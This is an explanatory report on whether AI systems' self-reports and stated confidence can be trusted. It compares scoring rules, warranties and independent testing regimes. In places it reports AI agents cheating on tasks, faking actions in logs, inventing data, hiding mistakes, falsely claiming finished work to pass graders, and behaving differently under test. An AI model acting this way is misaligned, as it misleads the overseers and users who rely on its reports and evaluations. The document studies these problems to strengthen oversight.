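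Newer models from some companies seem to break rules less often. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published independent tests of how often agents cheat on tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

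These tests measure conduct, not the truth of reports. They are still relevant because a model that breaks the rules in 0.8% of runs can hide a violation in at most 0.8% of them, even if it never admits one. A buyer could therefore get fewer hidden violations from a better-behaved model without that model being more honest. The 0.8% limit applies only to the kinds of rule-breaking that the test covered, so it wouldn't apply to a system that carelessly skipped six prescriptions and reported forty.

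### Checking reports against the record

Since a completion report describes past actions, the hospital can often check it without redoing the work. If the system reports forty prescriptions and the log shows that it opened only thirty-four, the report is false, and a simple program can find the discrepancy. But the log can't show that the system understood what it read, so the pharmacists would still need to mark a sample of the answers.

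Claims such as "the fault is fixed" are harder to check by counting. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* tested whether a language model could check them by comparing each report with the record of the work. When the researchers only asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of those that human reviewers had identified. A version with detailed guidance on common kinds of unfaithful claim caught 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. That makes it useful as a first check, but it would still miss about one unfaithful claim in eight.

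The record is better evidence than the report only if the agent cannot alter it. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked actions. The hospital should therefore take its log from the prescription database and the drug reference, which record each request they receive, rather than from a file that the system writes about itself.

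## Why would a system overclaim, and what if approval depended on its word?

A system can overclaim without any intention to deceive. During training, its maker scores its outputs and adjusts it to produce more of whatever scored well. If false claims score better than honest ones, the system learns to make false claims.

Much of the overconfidence comes from the later stages of training, which turn a model that continues text into an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six openly available models before and after these stages. On a multiple-choice exam, average accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points, while calibration error, measured from the probabilities the models gave to the options, rose by 13.1 points. Formatting the exam as a chat added another 2.7 points.

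### Grading that rewards guesses

Suppose an exam asks for the maximum daily dose of an obscure drug, and the system's best guess has a 10% chance of being right. Most exams for AI systems give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". The guess earns 0.1 points on average, and any chance of being right makes guessing better than saying "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is why models keep producing confident falsehoods. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

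An exam can discourage guessing by deducting points for errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points, then an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average. This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only when *p* is above a threshold *t*, the examiner sets *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

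For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives 2 by mistake.) An answer that is 80% likely to be right is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, so the system should give it. One that is 60% likely to be right is worth 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points, so the system should say "I don't know". The hospital pharmacist's 98% threshold gives a penalty of 49. This matches her costs, since a right answer saves her a $4 check and a wrong one costs her $196, net of that $4.

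*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applied a penalty of 4, equivalent to an 80% threshold, to products that look up answers in a collection of documents. It didn't tell the products about the penalty, so the scores reflect how readily each product, as sold, declines to answer, which is what a buyer needs to know.

A later experiment shows how accuracy scores can discourage a useful safeguard. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had four models answer 4,326 factual questions. With the safeguard, a model answered each question twice and declined if its answers conflicted. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%. The safer version would rank lower on accuracy, but if each wrong answer lost a point, it would score higher, at 0.52 to 0.43.

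When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in the question, the models declined more often as the penalty rose, but still not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found even less response to the stakes. They told ten models about penalties ranging from 0.1 to 100, and neither the models' stated confidence nor their willingness to answer changed much. The researchers then applied a simple rule that declined to answer whenever a model's stated confidence was below the threshold for that penalty. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09, though declining every question would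 have scored zero. The improvement shows that the model's stated confidence contained useful information that the model had not used in deciding whether to answer. A hospital should therefore build its threshold into the software, because telling the system that errors are serious may have little effect.

Developers can build systems that guess less, even when right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini declines many questions and makes far fewer errors than the older o4-mini, even though o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy. Right-or-wrong grading also can't explain why a system marks a guess "95% sure", because an exam that ignores stated confidence gives the same score whether the system writes 95% or 10%.

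### Raters who dislike hedging

Human preferences help explain the high numbers. In one common form of preference training, a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answers people choose, and its scores guide the assistant's training.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested how one openly available reward model scored different ways of answering questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" averaged 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's" averaged −1.86. An assistant trained on such scores would learn to leave out its doubts.

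The human choices behind such reward models showed a milder version of this pattern. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Emphatic wording was also slightly more common in the rejected texts. People therefore seem to dislike hedging without particularly liking emphasis. AI judges may share this preference. *Style over Substance?* (2026) found that AI reviewers of scientific papers consistently gave lower scores when a paper contained more hedges, while added emphasis did not reliably raise scores.

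Reward models reward higher numerical confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical answers. The reward models rated the more confident version higher, whether people had chosen or rejected the answer. A system trained with such reward models gains by writing "95% sure" even when its answer is poor.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models were still commonly biased against hedging, and reduced the bias by using the internal pattern that distinguishes hedged answers from direct ones. The corrected models scored hedged wrong answers above wrong answers stated directly. They also scored hedging higher in general, though the effect depended on how uncertain the reward model was. A maker who wants a system that overclaims less can therefore reduce this pressure.

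### Rewards for work that looks finished

Developers train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks, and the grader often can't check everything. Suppose a system has checked only 34 of 40 prescriptions. The grader inspects three at random and awards one point if the system reports a complete job and the inspection finds no gap. About 61% of the time, all three will be among the 34 the system checked. Falsely reporting that all 40 were checked therefore earns 0.61 points on average, while honestly reporting 34 earns nothing.

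This is the exam problem again, except that the system is now rewarded for getting past the grader, whether or not the work is right. If the grader deducts points for a false report, the deduction must exceed 0.61/0.39, or about 1.56 points, before the false report scores worse than the honest one. Partial credit for thirty-four honest checks would also help.

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents that show this pressure. Constantin (2026), in *Not solved*, describes them as cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data. 李 reports in *当AI开始"撒谎"，OpenAI披露旗舰模型六起"异常行为* that one model couldn't find the data it needed, so it invented plausible historical values and did not admit this until someone asked directly. Another model uploaded its answer to a coding task to the internet and presented it as something it had found with its browser, to earn a training reward. News.at's *Schummeln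 und schweigen* (2026) also reports that a model uploaded files it had made to support invented facts.

OpenAI says this kind of behaviour usually appears during training, so the incidents show what the rewards can encourage but not how often a finished product behaves this way. The company is strengthening the penalties for deception, but they will work only if graders catch enough of it, because undetected deception is still rewarded.

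### Scoring rules that reward honest confidence

A *proper scoring rule*, such as the Brier score, gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting the probability they believe. Under the Brier score, if an answer has probability *q* of being right and the system states confidence *c*, the expected penalty is *q*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *q*)*c*². This equals (*c* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), so the system minimises its expected penalty by honestly stating *c* = *q*. A system with a 60% chance of being right therefore has an expected penalty of 0.24 if it states 60% confidence and 0.40 if it states 100%.

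Some rules that look just as sensible reward exaggeration. If the examiner used the plain gap instead of the squared one, the expected penalty would be 0.48 for saying 60% and 0.40 for saying 100%, so the system would do best by claiming certainty.

Training on the Brier score alone has a different flaw, because a system could get a perfect score by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence. RLCR, a training method that Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025, therefore adds a point for each right answer. The reward is *z* − (*c* − *z*)², where *c* is the system's stated confidence and *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the system honestly reports its chance of being right, *q*, its expected reward is *q*², which rises with *q*, so the system still gains by finding the best answer.

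In practice, this reward has improved calibration more easily than discrimination. When *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* applied RLCR to an 8-billion-parameter model, calibration error fell but AUROC didn't rise. The model had only shifted among the few confidence scores it usually gave until they fit its average accuracy.

The paper attributes the problem to the confidence levels that a model states during training. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the outputs that a model produces, and before training the models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. Training therefore had few chances to reinforce low confidence on hard questions, though it might have earned a better reward there.

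To fix this, the researchers first taught the model to use a wider range of confidence levels. They had it attempt each question 50 times and gave each response a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model solved a question 60% of the time, its right answers got a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%. They then trained it on equal numbers of examples for each target. Across 16 sets of problems and five reinforcement learning methods, this first stage improved both calibration and discrimination and left accuracy about the same.

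This is good evidence that training can make stated confidence more honest without making a model less accurate. However, the experiments used fairly small models and problems whose answers software can check. A maker who wants to train confidence about drug interactions the same way needs many questions with reliable answers.

### When the seller trains the speaker

The maker decides which rewards to use and wants to sell the product. Suppose a company trains two versions of the hospital's system, and hospital committees prefer the one that sounds surer in demonstrations. If the company keeps that version, the system's praise of itself will serve the seller's interest, even if nobody meant to mislead anyone.

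Economists use *cheap talk* to mean a statement that the speaker can make without effort or penalty and that the listener can't verify. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk conveys less information the more the speaker's and listener's interests differ.

Suppose products vary evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and the hospital gives each product an amount of work that matches its expected quality. The seller knows the quality and wants the hospital to hand over 10 points more work than that. If the hospital believed exact figures, every seller would inflate them. The most a seller can credibly say is whether the quality is below or above 30. The hospital then hands over 15 points of work for "below" and 65 for "above", the midpoints of the two ranges. A seller with a product at 30 would like 40 points of work, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so sellers below 30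 prefer to say "below" and sellers above 30 prefer to say "above". If sellers want 25 points or more of extra work, the hospital can learn nothing from statements of this kind.

A seller who earns the same from every sale, whether the product is good or bad, is in that last position. So is a maker who can train a system to say "I am reliable" and faces no consequences if the system isn't.

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why sellers may reveal even mediocre results when buyers can verify them. Suppose five products have accuracies of 99%, 97%, 95%, 93% and 91%, and each maker can publish its true result or stay silent, but can't publish a false one. If all five stay silent, the buyer assumes the average, 95%, so the makers of the two best products gain by publishing. The remaining three then average 93%, so the maker of the 95% product publishes too. That leaves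 an average of 92%, so the maker of the 93% product also publishes. The buyer can then infer that the last silent maker has the worst product.

The argument holds only if publishing results is cheap, the buyer knows they exist, and makers can't falsify them or pick the best of several tests. A line on the screen that reads "95% sure" doesn't meet these conditions, but a complete record of stated confidences and outcomes, on cases the hospital chose, comes much closer.

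### Making self-reports count

Suppose a health authority has records on 100 systems, half of which are adequate. Forty of the adequate systems and ten of the inadequate ones report an average confidence above 95%. High confidence looks like useful evidence, because 80% of the systems that report it are adequate. The authority therefore decides to approve every system that reports an average above 95%.

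The makers of the other 50 systems can now win approval by raising their systems' stated confidence, which is much easier than raising accuracy. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens if none, half or all of them do so, assuming that makers of adequate and inadequate systems are equally willing.

| Makers below the line who raise stated confidence | Adequate systems approved | Inadequate systems approved | Share of approved systems that are adequate |
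|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Half | 45 | 30 | 60% |
| All | 50 | 50 | 50% |

No system has become less accurate, but if half the makers respond, the authority approves three times as many inadequate systems as it expected. If all respond, stated confidence no longer carries any information. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the general point in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control.

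Raising a system's stated confidence can be very easy. In the tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, presenting an answer as the model's own raised stated confidence by 18 points. A maker could get a similar result by adding a sentence to the system's instructions, and the authority could not foresee the change from its records from before the rule.

A rule that rewards confidence would also discourage admissions of fault. OpenAI's confession training depends on not penalising a model for these admissions. If buyers reject products that admit faults, they reintroduce the penalty and give the company a commercial reason to train its models to confess less. A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so its reports during approval may not match its reports in use.

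### Outcome scores and warranties

Supporters of self-reports can reply that the authority rewarded the wrong thing and should have scored stated confidence against outcomes, on cases the makers had never seen. A system that is right 90% of the time would then get a worse Brier score by claiming 95%.

This reply is right about the direction of the incentive, but the incentive may be weak. If a system is right 90% of the time, claiming 95% worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.05², or 0.0025. If higher stated confidence also helps the maker, such as by impressing customers, the maker benefits from a modest exaggeration. Suppose this benefit is *b* times the stated confidence *c*, and the system is right with probability *q*. The maker then maximises *bc* − (*c* − *q*)² by claiming *c* = *q* + *b*/2. With *b* = 0.1, a system that is right 90% of the time will claim 95%. Doubling the weight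 of the Brier score halves the exaggeration to 2.5 points. To eliminate it, the authority would have to ensure that high confidence brings no benefit of its own.

A warranty can create a stronger incentive. Suppose the hospital pays the maker $4, the cost of a manual check, for every answer the system marks "no check needed", and the maker pays the hospital $200 whenever such an answer is wrong. The maker profits on average from marking an answer only if the answer's chance of being right is above 98%, which is also the pharmacist's threshold. The maker therefore loses money if the system overstates its reliability and gains if the system gets better at recognising its right answers. If the hospital wants to keep some of the savings, it can halve both payments and bear half the risk, and the threshold stays the same.

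A maker's willingness to sign a warranty is also informative, as Grossman pointed out in 1981. Suppose the maker promises that answers marked "95%" will be right at least 93% of the time, and agrees to pay $200 for each error beyond that. On 10,000 such answers a year, the warranty allows 700 errors. If the answers are right 95% of the time, the maker can expect about 500 errors and no bill. If they are right only 88% of the time, it can expect about 1,200 errors and a bill of $100,000. In that case, the maker will probably refuse to sign or ask for a higher price.

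But the warranty works only if someone finds the errors. If the hospital's staff notice only one error in ten, the worse product will appear to have made 120 errors, and its maker will pay nothing. The hospital therefore has to check a random sample of the answers and estimate the total from it. The contract should also set a minimum share of answers that the system must mark "95%", or the maker could avoid paying by rarely using that mark.

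Payment also can't undo the harm to a patient, and the maker may be unable to pay. *OpenAI admits its AI models have learned to cheat* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports that insurers had already been asking for months who pays when an AI system misbehaves, and that OpenAI's September disclosures made the question more urgent. A small company with few assets and no insurance loses little by signing a generous warranty, so the hospital should find out whether the maker could afford the payments before treating its signature as evidence.

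## What do independent testing regimes accept as evidence?

A warranty pays the hospital only after something has gone wrong. Armed forces and regulators usually want evidence beforehand, and they have long dealt with sellers who praise their own products. Useful points to compare in their rules are who runs the test, whether the maker's claims count, and whether they cover the system's own confidence.

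### Weapons testing in the United States

The US armed forces test a new weapon in two ways. *Developmental testing* checks whether the system and its parts meet their technical specifications and the contract, while engineers can still change the design. *Operational testing* checks whether ordinary troops can carry out a mission with the finished system, in conditions as close to combat as possible. According to the National Academies, these are separate phases for aircraft, and an aircraft that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing.

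The testers were not always independent. According to an older National Academies volume, test agencies before 1970 often reported to the organisations developing the weapons, and their results almost never went directly to decision-makers. In 1983 Congress created a separate office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Members of Congress who oppose recent cuts to the office wrote that the Senate voted 91 to 5 to create it, after scandals that included malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

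Under Section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a major weapon programme can't go beyond a small first production run until operational testing is complete. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve the test plan in writing and decide how many weapons the testers need. Afterwards, the Director tells the Secretary of Defense and Congress whether the tests were adequate and whether they confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

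A contractor's claims can help a weapon reach operational testing, but they can't replace the test. The contractor's employees may help run the test only in jobs they will also do when the weapon is deployed in combat. A company that helped develop the weapon may not help set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance. An assessment based only on simulation, computer models or programme documents doesn't count as an operational test.

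The statute does not address self-reports. It excludes the contractor's employees, and an AI model is not one. But if the testers let a model grade its own answers, the contractor would have trained the grader, which is the sort of influence the statute is meant to prevent.

### Military rules for AI

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI, distinguishes four sets of data. Developers use the first to train a model and the second to adjust it. Developers and testers share the third so that both can measure the finished model in the same way. The testers keep the fourth, the independent test set, to themselves. It must share no examples with the other three and must include some cases unlike those in the training data.

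Testers may also use the contractor's own results. The hospital could likewise read the maker's test report to find likely weaknesses, then base its decision on how the system answers questions the maker has never seen.

Under the manual, testers measure how often a system does its tasks correctly and whether users can predict what it will do. The procedures contain no rule on the system's stated confidence. They also exclude generative AI, the kind that writes text or produces images, until test methods mature, so they don't cover the language models that make most of the self-reports in the studies above.

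The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing explains why the usual test plans can miss failures. Testers normally try a limited number of conditions and assume that performance changes smoothly between them. Engineers know that an aircraft's behaviour changes abruptly near the speed of sound, so they can test that region closely. They have no comparable theory to predict where a machine-learning system's behaviour will change abruptly. The hospital's system might handle "5 mg daily" correctly and fail on "5mg od", which means the same thing.

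The guidebook recommends measuring worst-case performance separately from average performance. Testers can search for failures by using each test result to choose the next input. The system's stated confidence also needs to be tested this way.

The guidebook includes advice from the Pentagon's chief AI office that testers should compare the accuracy and uncertainty of the information a system provides with what its users need, and check whether users' trust matches the system's performance. The office also advises testers not to rely only on what operators report about their own awareness of a situation, and to assess training with representative troops rather than engineers, contractors or hand-picked "golden" crews.

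Guidance of this kind was overdue, since the National Academies found in 2023 that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and maintaining AI. The few AI projects the committee knew of, such as the image-analysis project Maven, had been added to major programmes already in service. One speaker told the committee that testers were "not classically trained" for this work.

The committee also concluded that the old sequence of developmental and then operational testing does not work for AI. Deployed models are certain to meet conditions that were missing from their training data, so they need continual retraining and retesting. This requires an aircraft to record the cases in which its model goes wrong and send them back in a usable form, which the Air Force was not equipped to do.

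### The Pentagon's test office after the 2025 cuts

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink. Counts of its earlier size differ. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) gives 94 employees, to be replaced by 30 civilians and 15 service members. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 authorised civilian posts, cut to 30. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists posts by department in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its figures add up to 89 civilian posts in May 2025, which fell to 30 in June and then rose to 45 by January 2026.

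The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 within a year. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity. Remaining staff took on more programmes, some in fields they didn't know well, and the end of a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. They told the auditors that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults.

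Hegseth's memo projected that the cuts would save $300 million a year and make the force more efficient. Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. GAO's evidence comes largely from the remaining staff, who have an interest in what GAO concludes, but the loss of posts and programmes is documented.

Many new weapons also fall outside the office's oversight. By February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route to production. According to Military Times, its staff warned that the armed services could use such routes to avoid operational testing.

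DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes plans to draw on data from contractors' tests, developmental tests and early use, and to reduce or eliminate the barriers between them. This could reveal faults while they are still cheap to fix, but it would also give makers' evidence more weight when fewer officials are available to question it. Outsiders may find the results harder to follow because DOT&E's website no longer carried its unclassified annual reports by the end of July 2026, according to the letter from the Office of Senator Warren.

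The Pentagon's priority for AI is speed. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, describes a January strategy that sets new timelines for development and calls for an "AI-first" force. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts a few weeks after the strategy appeared. Eisner (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials acknowledge AI projects don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines.

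The Pentagon plans new ways of testing. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) describes Ender's Foundry, a project to speed up simulation and testing with AI. ExecutiveGov reports on "Mystic Depot", a proposed system that would test newly released models on mission-specific tasks and check whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. DefenseScoop reports that in January 2026 the Defense Intelligence Agency asked companies for better methods of testing AI. These projects may eventually fill the gap the manual leaves for generative AI, but the requests and proposals do not yet provide test results.

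### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rarely tests a medical device itself. The maker runs the studies and submits them, and the agency's reviewers decide whether the evidence is good enough. For most devices that need clearance, the maker gets it by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It recommends that makers test a device on data kept separate from its training data, report results for relevant groups of patients, and plan how to monitor performance after sale. It also recommends that they assess the uncertainty in a device's output and explain it to users. Makers don't have to follow these recommendations, but the FDA will probably question those who ignore them.

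A study run for the maker can still be judged independently. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist. Its trial, which Abràmoff and colleagues reported that year, enrolled 900 people at ten primary-care sites. The protocol required the system to detect more than 85% of cases and to clear more than 82.5% of healthy patients. A separate reading centre established the right answers. The system passed both thresholds, detecting 87.2% of cases and clearing 90.7% of healthy patients.

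This trial was not fully independent, because the system's maker paid for it and stood to gain from it. But the maker could not change the thresholds after seeing the results, and the system had no part in grading its own answers.

The hospital's drug-interaction product might never go through such a review. Since 2016, US law has exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions, provided they can examine the basis for its recommendations themselves. The hospital should therefore ask whether the FDA has reviewed the product, and for which use.

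### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a prediction model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, before outsiders had published a thorough test of it. The model estimated every 15 minutes whether a patient was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic told hospitals that the model's AUROC was 0.76 to 0.83.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The researchers counted only scores from before the sepsis began, because a later warning gives doctors little help, and found an AUROC of 0.63.

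At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, so about seven in eight flagged stays were false alarms. It missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. It flagged only 183 cases in which doctors had not given antibiotics promptly, so it rarely detected sepsis that doctors didn't already suspect.

Much of the gap seems to come from the timing of the scores. When the researchers also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the AUROC rose to 0.80, which is within Epic's range. By then doctors have often ordered tests and treatment, which can raise the score. Epic's figure could therefore be correct for the test Epic ran and still mislead a hospital that wants an early warning.

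Epic objected that hospitals adjust the model before using it. Changing the alert threshold would trade false alarms against missed cases, but it wouldn't change the AUROC, which covers every threshold. Retraining the model on a hospital's own patients could change it, and Epic later released a version that allows this. In 2023 Lyons and colleagues tested the original model at nine hospitals in a single network and found that its AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.73 across hospitals.

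The sepsis score is a prediction about a patient, not a self-report, but the hospital's committee can use the example to work out what to ask about a claim such as "95% sure". The committee needs to know which cases the maker used, who decided the right answers, and whether the figure was available in time to affect the pharmacist's decision.

### European and US federal rules

The EU's AI Act (2024) sets requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who gets credit. The maker must test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and must declare its accuracy in the instructions for use. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

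For most uses on the Act's list, however, the maker also assesses whether it has met the requirements, and no outside body checks this before sale. Some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, need an outside assessor unless the maker has fully applied recognised standards. AI in a product that already needs outside assessment under other EU laws, as many medical devices do, goes through that process. The Act has no specific rule on stated confidence, though it requires the people who oversee a system to understand its limits and the danger of relying on it too much.

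The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moves the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Until then, a buyer can ask for a declared accuracy figure in the contract but can't assume the Act guarantees one.

An April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget requires US federal agencies to test AI for "high-impact" uses before deployment, in a way that reflects the results they expect in real use. If an agency has no access to the model's inner workings, its staff can question the system and record its answers. They can also send the vendor test data and get results back, but then the vendor runs the test and sees the questions. The memorandum also requires an independent review, which the agency's own staff may do if they had no direct part in developing the system.

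A US executive order of July 2025 is unusual in requiring language models bought by agencies to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It sets no calibration standard, so a model that hedged every answer might appear to comply. OMB's instructions for applying the order rely heavily on vendors' documents, such as published descriptions of a model and its limits.

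These rules govern purchase and use, but frontier AI companies largely decide for themselves whether a model is ready for release. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement standards, is building an alternative source of evidence. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a service that will grade models in selected areas on data that only NIST holds. Companies can't train their models on this data if NIST keeps it secret.

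| Regime | Who runs the test | Do makers' claims count? | What the rules say about the system's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US weapons | Military testers, with DOT&E overseeing major programmes | Contractors' data can inform the evaluation but can't replace the operational test | No rule in the AI test manual; the guidebook advises comparing uncertainty with users' needs |
| US medical devices | Usually the maker, with the FDA reviewing the evidence | Yes, if studies support them | Draft guidance asks makers to assess and explain uncertainty |
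| EU high-risk AI | The maker for most listed uses; an outside body also assesses some biometric systems and regulated products | Yes, and makers must declare accuracy | No specific rule |
| US federal agencies | The agency, or the vendor with the agency's data | Yes, but high-impact uses also need testing | Language models must acknowledge uncertainty; no standard of calibration |

None of these regimes accepts a system's confidence in place of a test. They differ much more in how much they trust the maker. The military rules are the strictest because they also limit who may run the test and set its criteria.

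### How doctors earn a licence

A new doctor gets a licence by passing tests that examiners set and mark and by working under senior doctors' supervision, not by vouching for her own competence. A 2006 review by Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues supports this practice. It covered studies that compared physicians' ratings of themselves with outside measures of competence. In 13 of 20 comparisons, the two had little or no relationship, or an inverse one. In several studies, the least skilled physicians and the most confident ones were the least accurate in judging themselves.

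Doctors' confidence in single diagnoses can be just as misleading. Meyer and colleagues (2013) gave 118 physicians two easier cases and two harder ones. The physicians diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. This hard-easy effect also appears in language models.

People assess themselves more accurately when the measure is how they handle a particular question. Eva and Regehr found that students were poor at predicting their overall scores, but took longer over questions they went on to get wrong and were more likely to skip them when they could. A broad claim of competence can therefore be almost worthless even when a person's hesitation over one question is informative. Similarly, a product's general claim to know about drug interactions may be almost worthless even if its confidence in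 single answers is useful, so the hospital should test the two separately.

The comparison with doctors is limited because a supplier can replace the hospital's model overnight, whereas a doctor's knowledge changes little in the month after she passes an examination. Doctors also hold licences, which models don't, and can lose them for carelessness.

### The case against independent testing

Independent testing is expensive, especially when errors must be very rare. The hospital's 299 dangerous pairs are enough to test for a limit of 1 miss in 100, but a limit of 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000. If two pharmacists each spent two minutes on every pair, marking them would take 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. Few hospitals could afford this for every product. A shared test such as NIST's would spread the cost, although it couldn't reproduce each hospital's patients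 and records software.

Delay can also cause harm. If a system would prevent two serious errors a month, a six-month test allows twelve errors that the hospital could have avoided. Supporters of faster approval are right to count this harm. But nobody knows before the test whether the system would prevent errors or cause them, so a limited trial, with pharmacists checking every answer, is easier to justify than skipping the test.

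Even a costly test can miss the conditions that matter. Wu and colleagues (2021) examined public summaries for 130 medical AI devices that the FDA had authorised. For 126 devices, the summaries described only retrospective studies, which use records collected in the past. For 93, the summaries reported no evaluation at more than one site. CNAS (2025), a US defence think tank, similarly says that technical measures of a weapon's performance may not match its performance in operation. An outside tester who uses the wrong cases can mislead as much as the maker, although the tester has less reason to choose cases that flatter the system.

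The hardest problem is that AI systems change after approval. If a test takes four months and the maker updates its model every three, each version will be out of date by the time the hospital approves it. Repeated testing also gives the maker more chances to pass by luck. A version that misses 1 in 100 dangerous pairs has about a 5% chance of getting through the 299-pair test without a miss. If the maker submits twelve such versions in a year, and the hospital draws fresh cases for each, the chance that at least one passes is 46%. Reusing the same cases would save work, but the maker could gradually learn them.

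Regulators have responded by approving some changes in advance. The FDA lets a maker submit a plan that describes future changes and how it will test them. If the agency accepts the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but not for changes that the maker specified at the start. Both rules make frequent updates practical and leave more of the later testing to the maker.

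Under the Pentagon's manual, each programme must also specify in advance which events will trigger a new test, and testers should support ways of returning to an earlier version if problems appear. A hospital could copy both safeguards. It could write into its contract that the supplier may not change the model without notice, and that the old version stays in use until the new one has passed.

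## Do AI companies rely on their models' word when they approve a release?

The hospital's supplier probably bought access to the language model in its product from a company such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Anthropic has published the most about how it decides whether a model is ready for release. In its reports, Claude's opinion of itself has almost no formal weight. But Claude models also search transcripts, score tests and repair test code, so they produce much of the evidence about Claude models.

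### The documents behind a release

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model. It also expects to publish a *risk report*, which covers the whole company, every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February assesses all the company's models, including those that only its staff use, and the safeguards around them. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk of harm is acceptably low. A group inside the company usually makes the final decision on a release. At Google DeepMind, for example, a Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google (2026).

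Outside groups may test a model before release or review the company's documents. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), an early example of such a document, came with two reviews, one by Anthropic staff and one by METR.

Outside testers can run out of hard enough tests. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed, so the results could not set an upper limit on its ability. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR drew on the record of earlier models and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic, so the company's claims counted even in an outside test.

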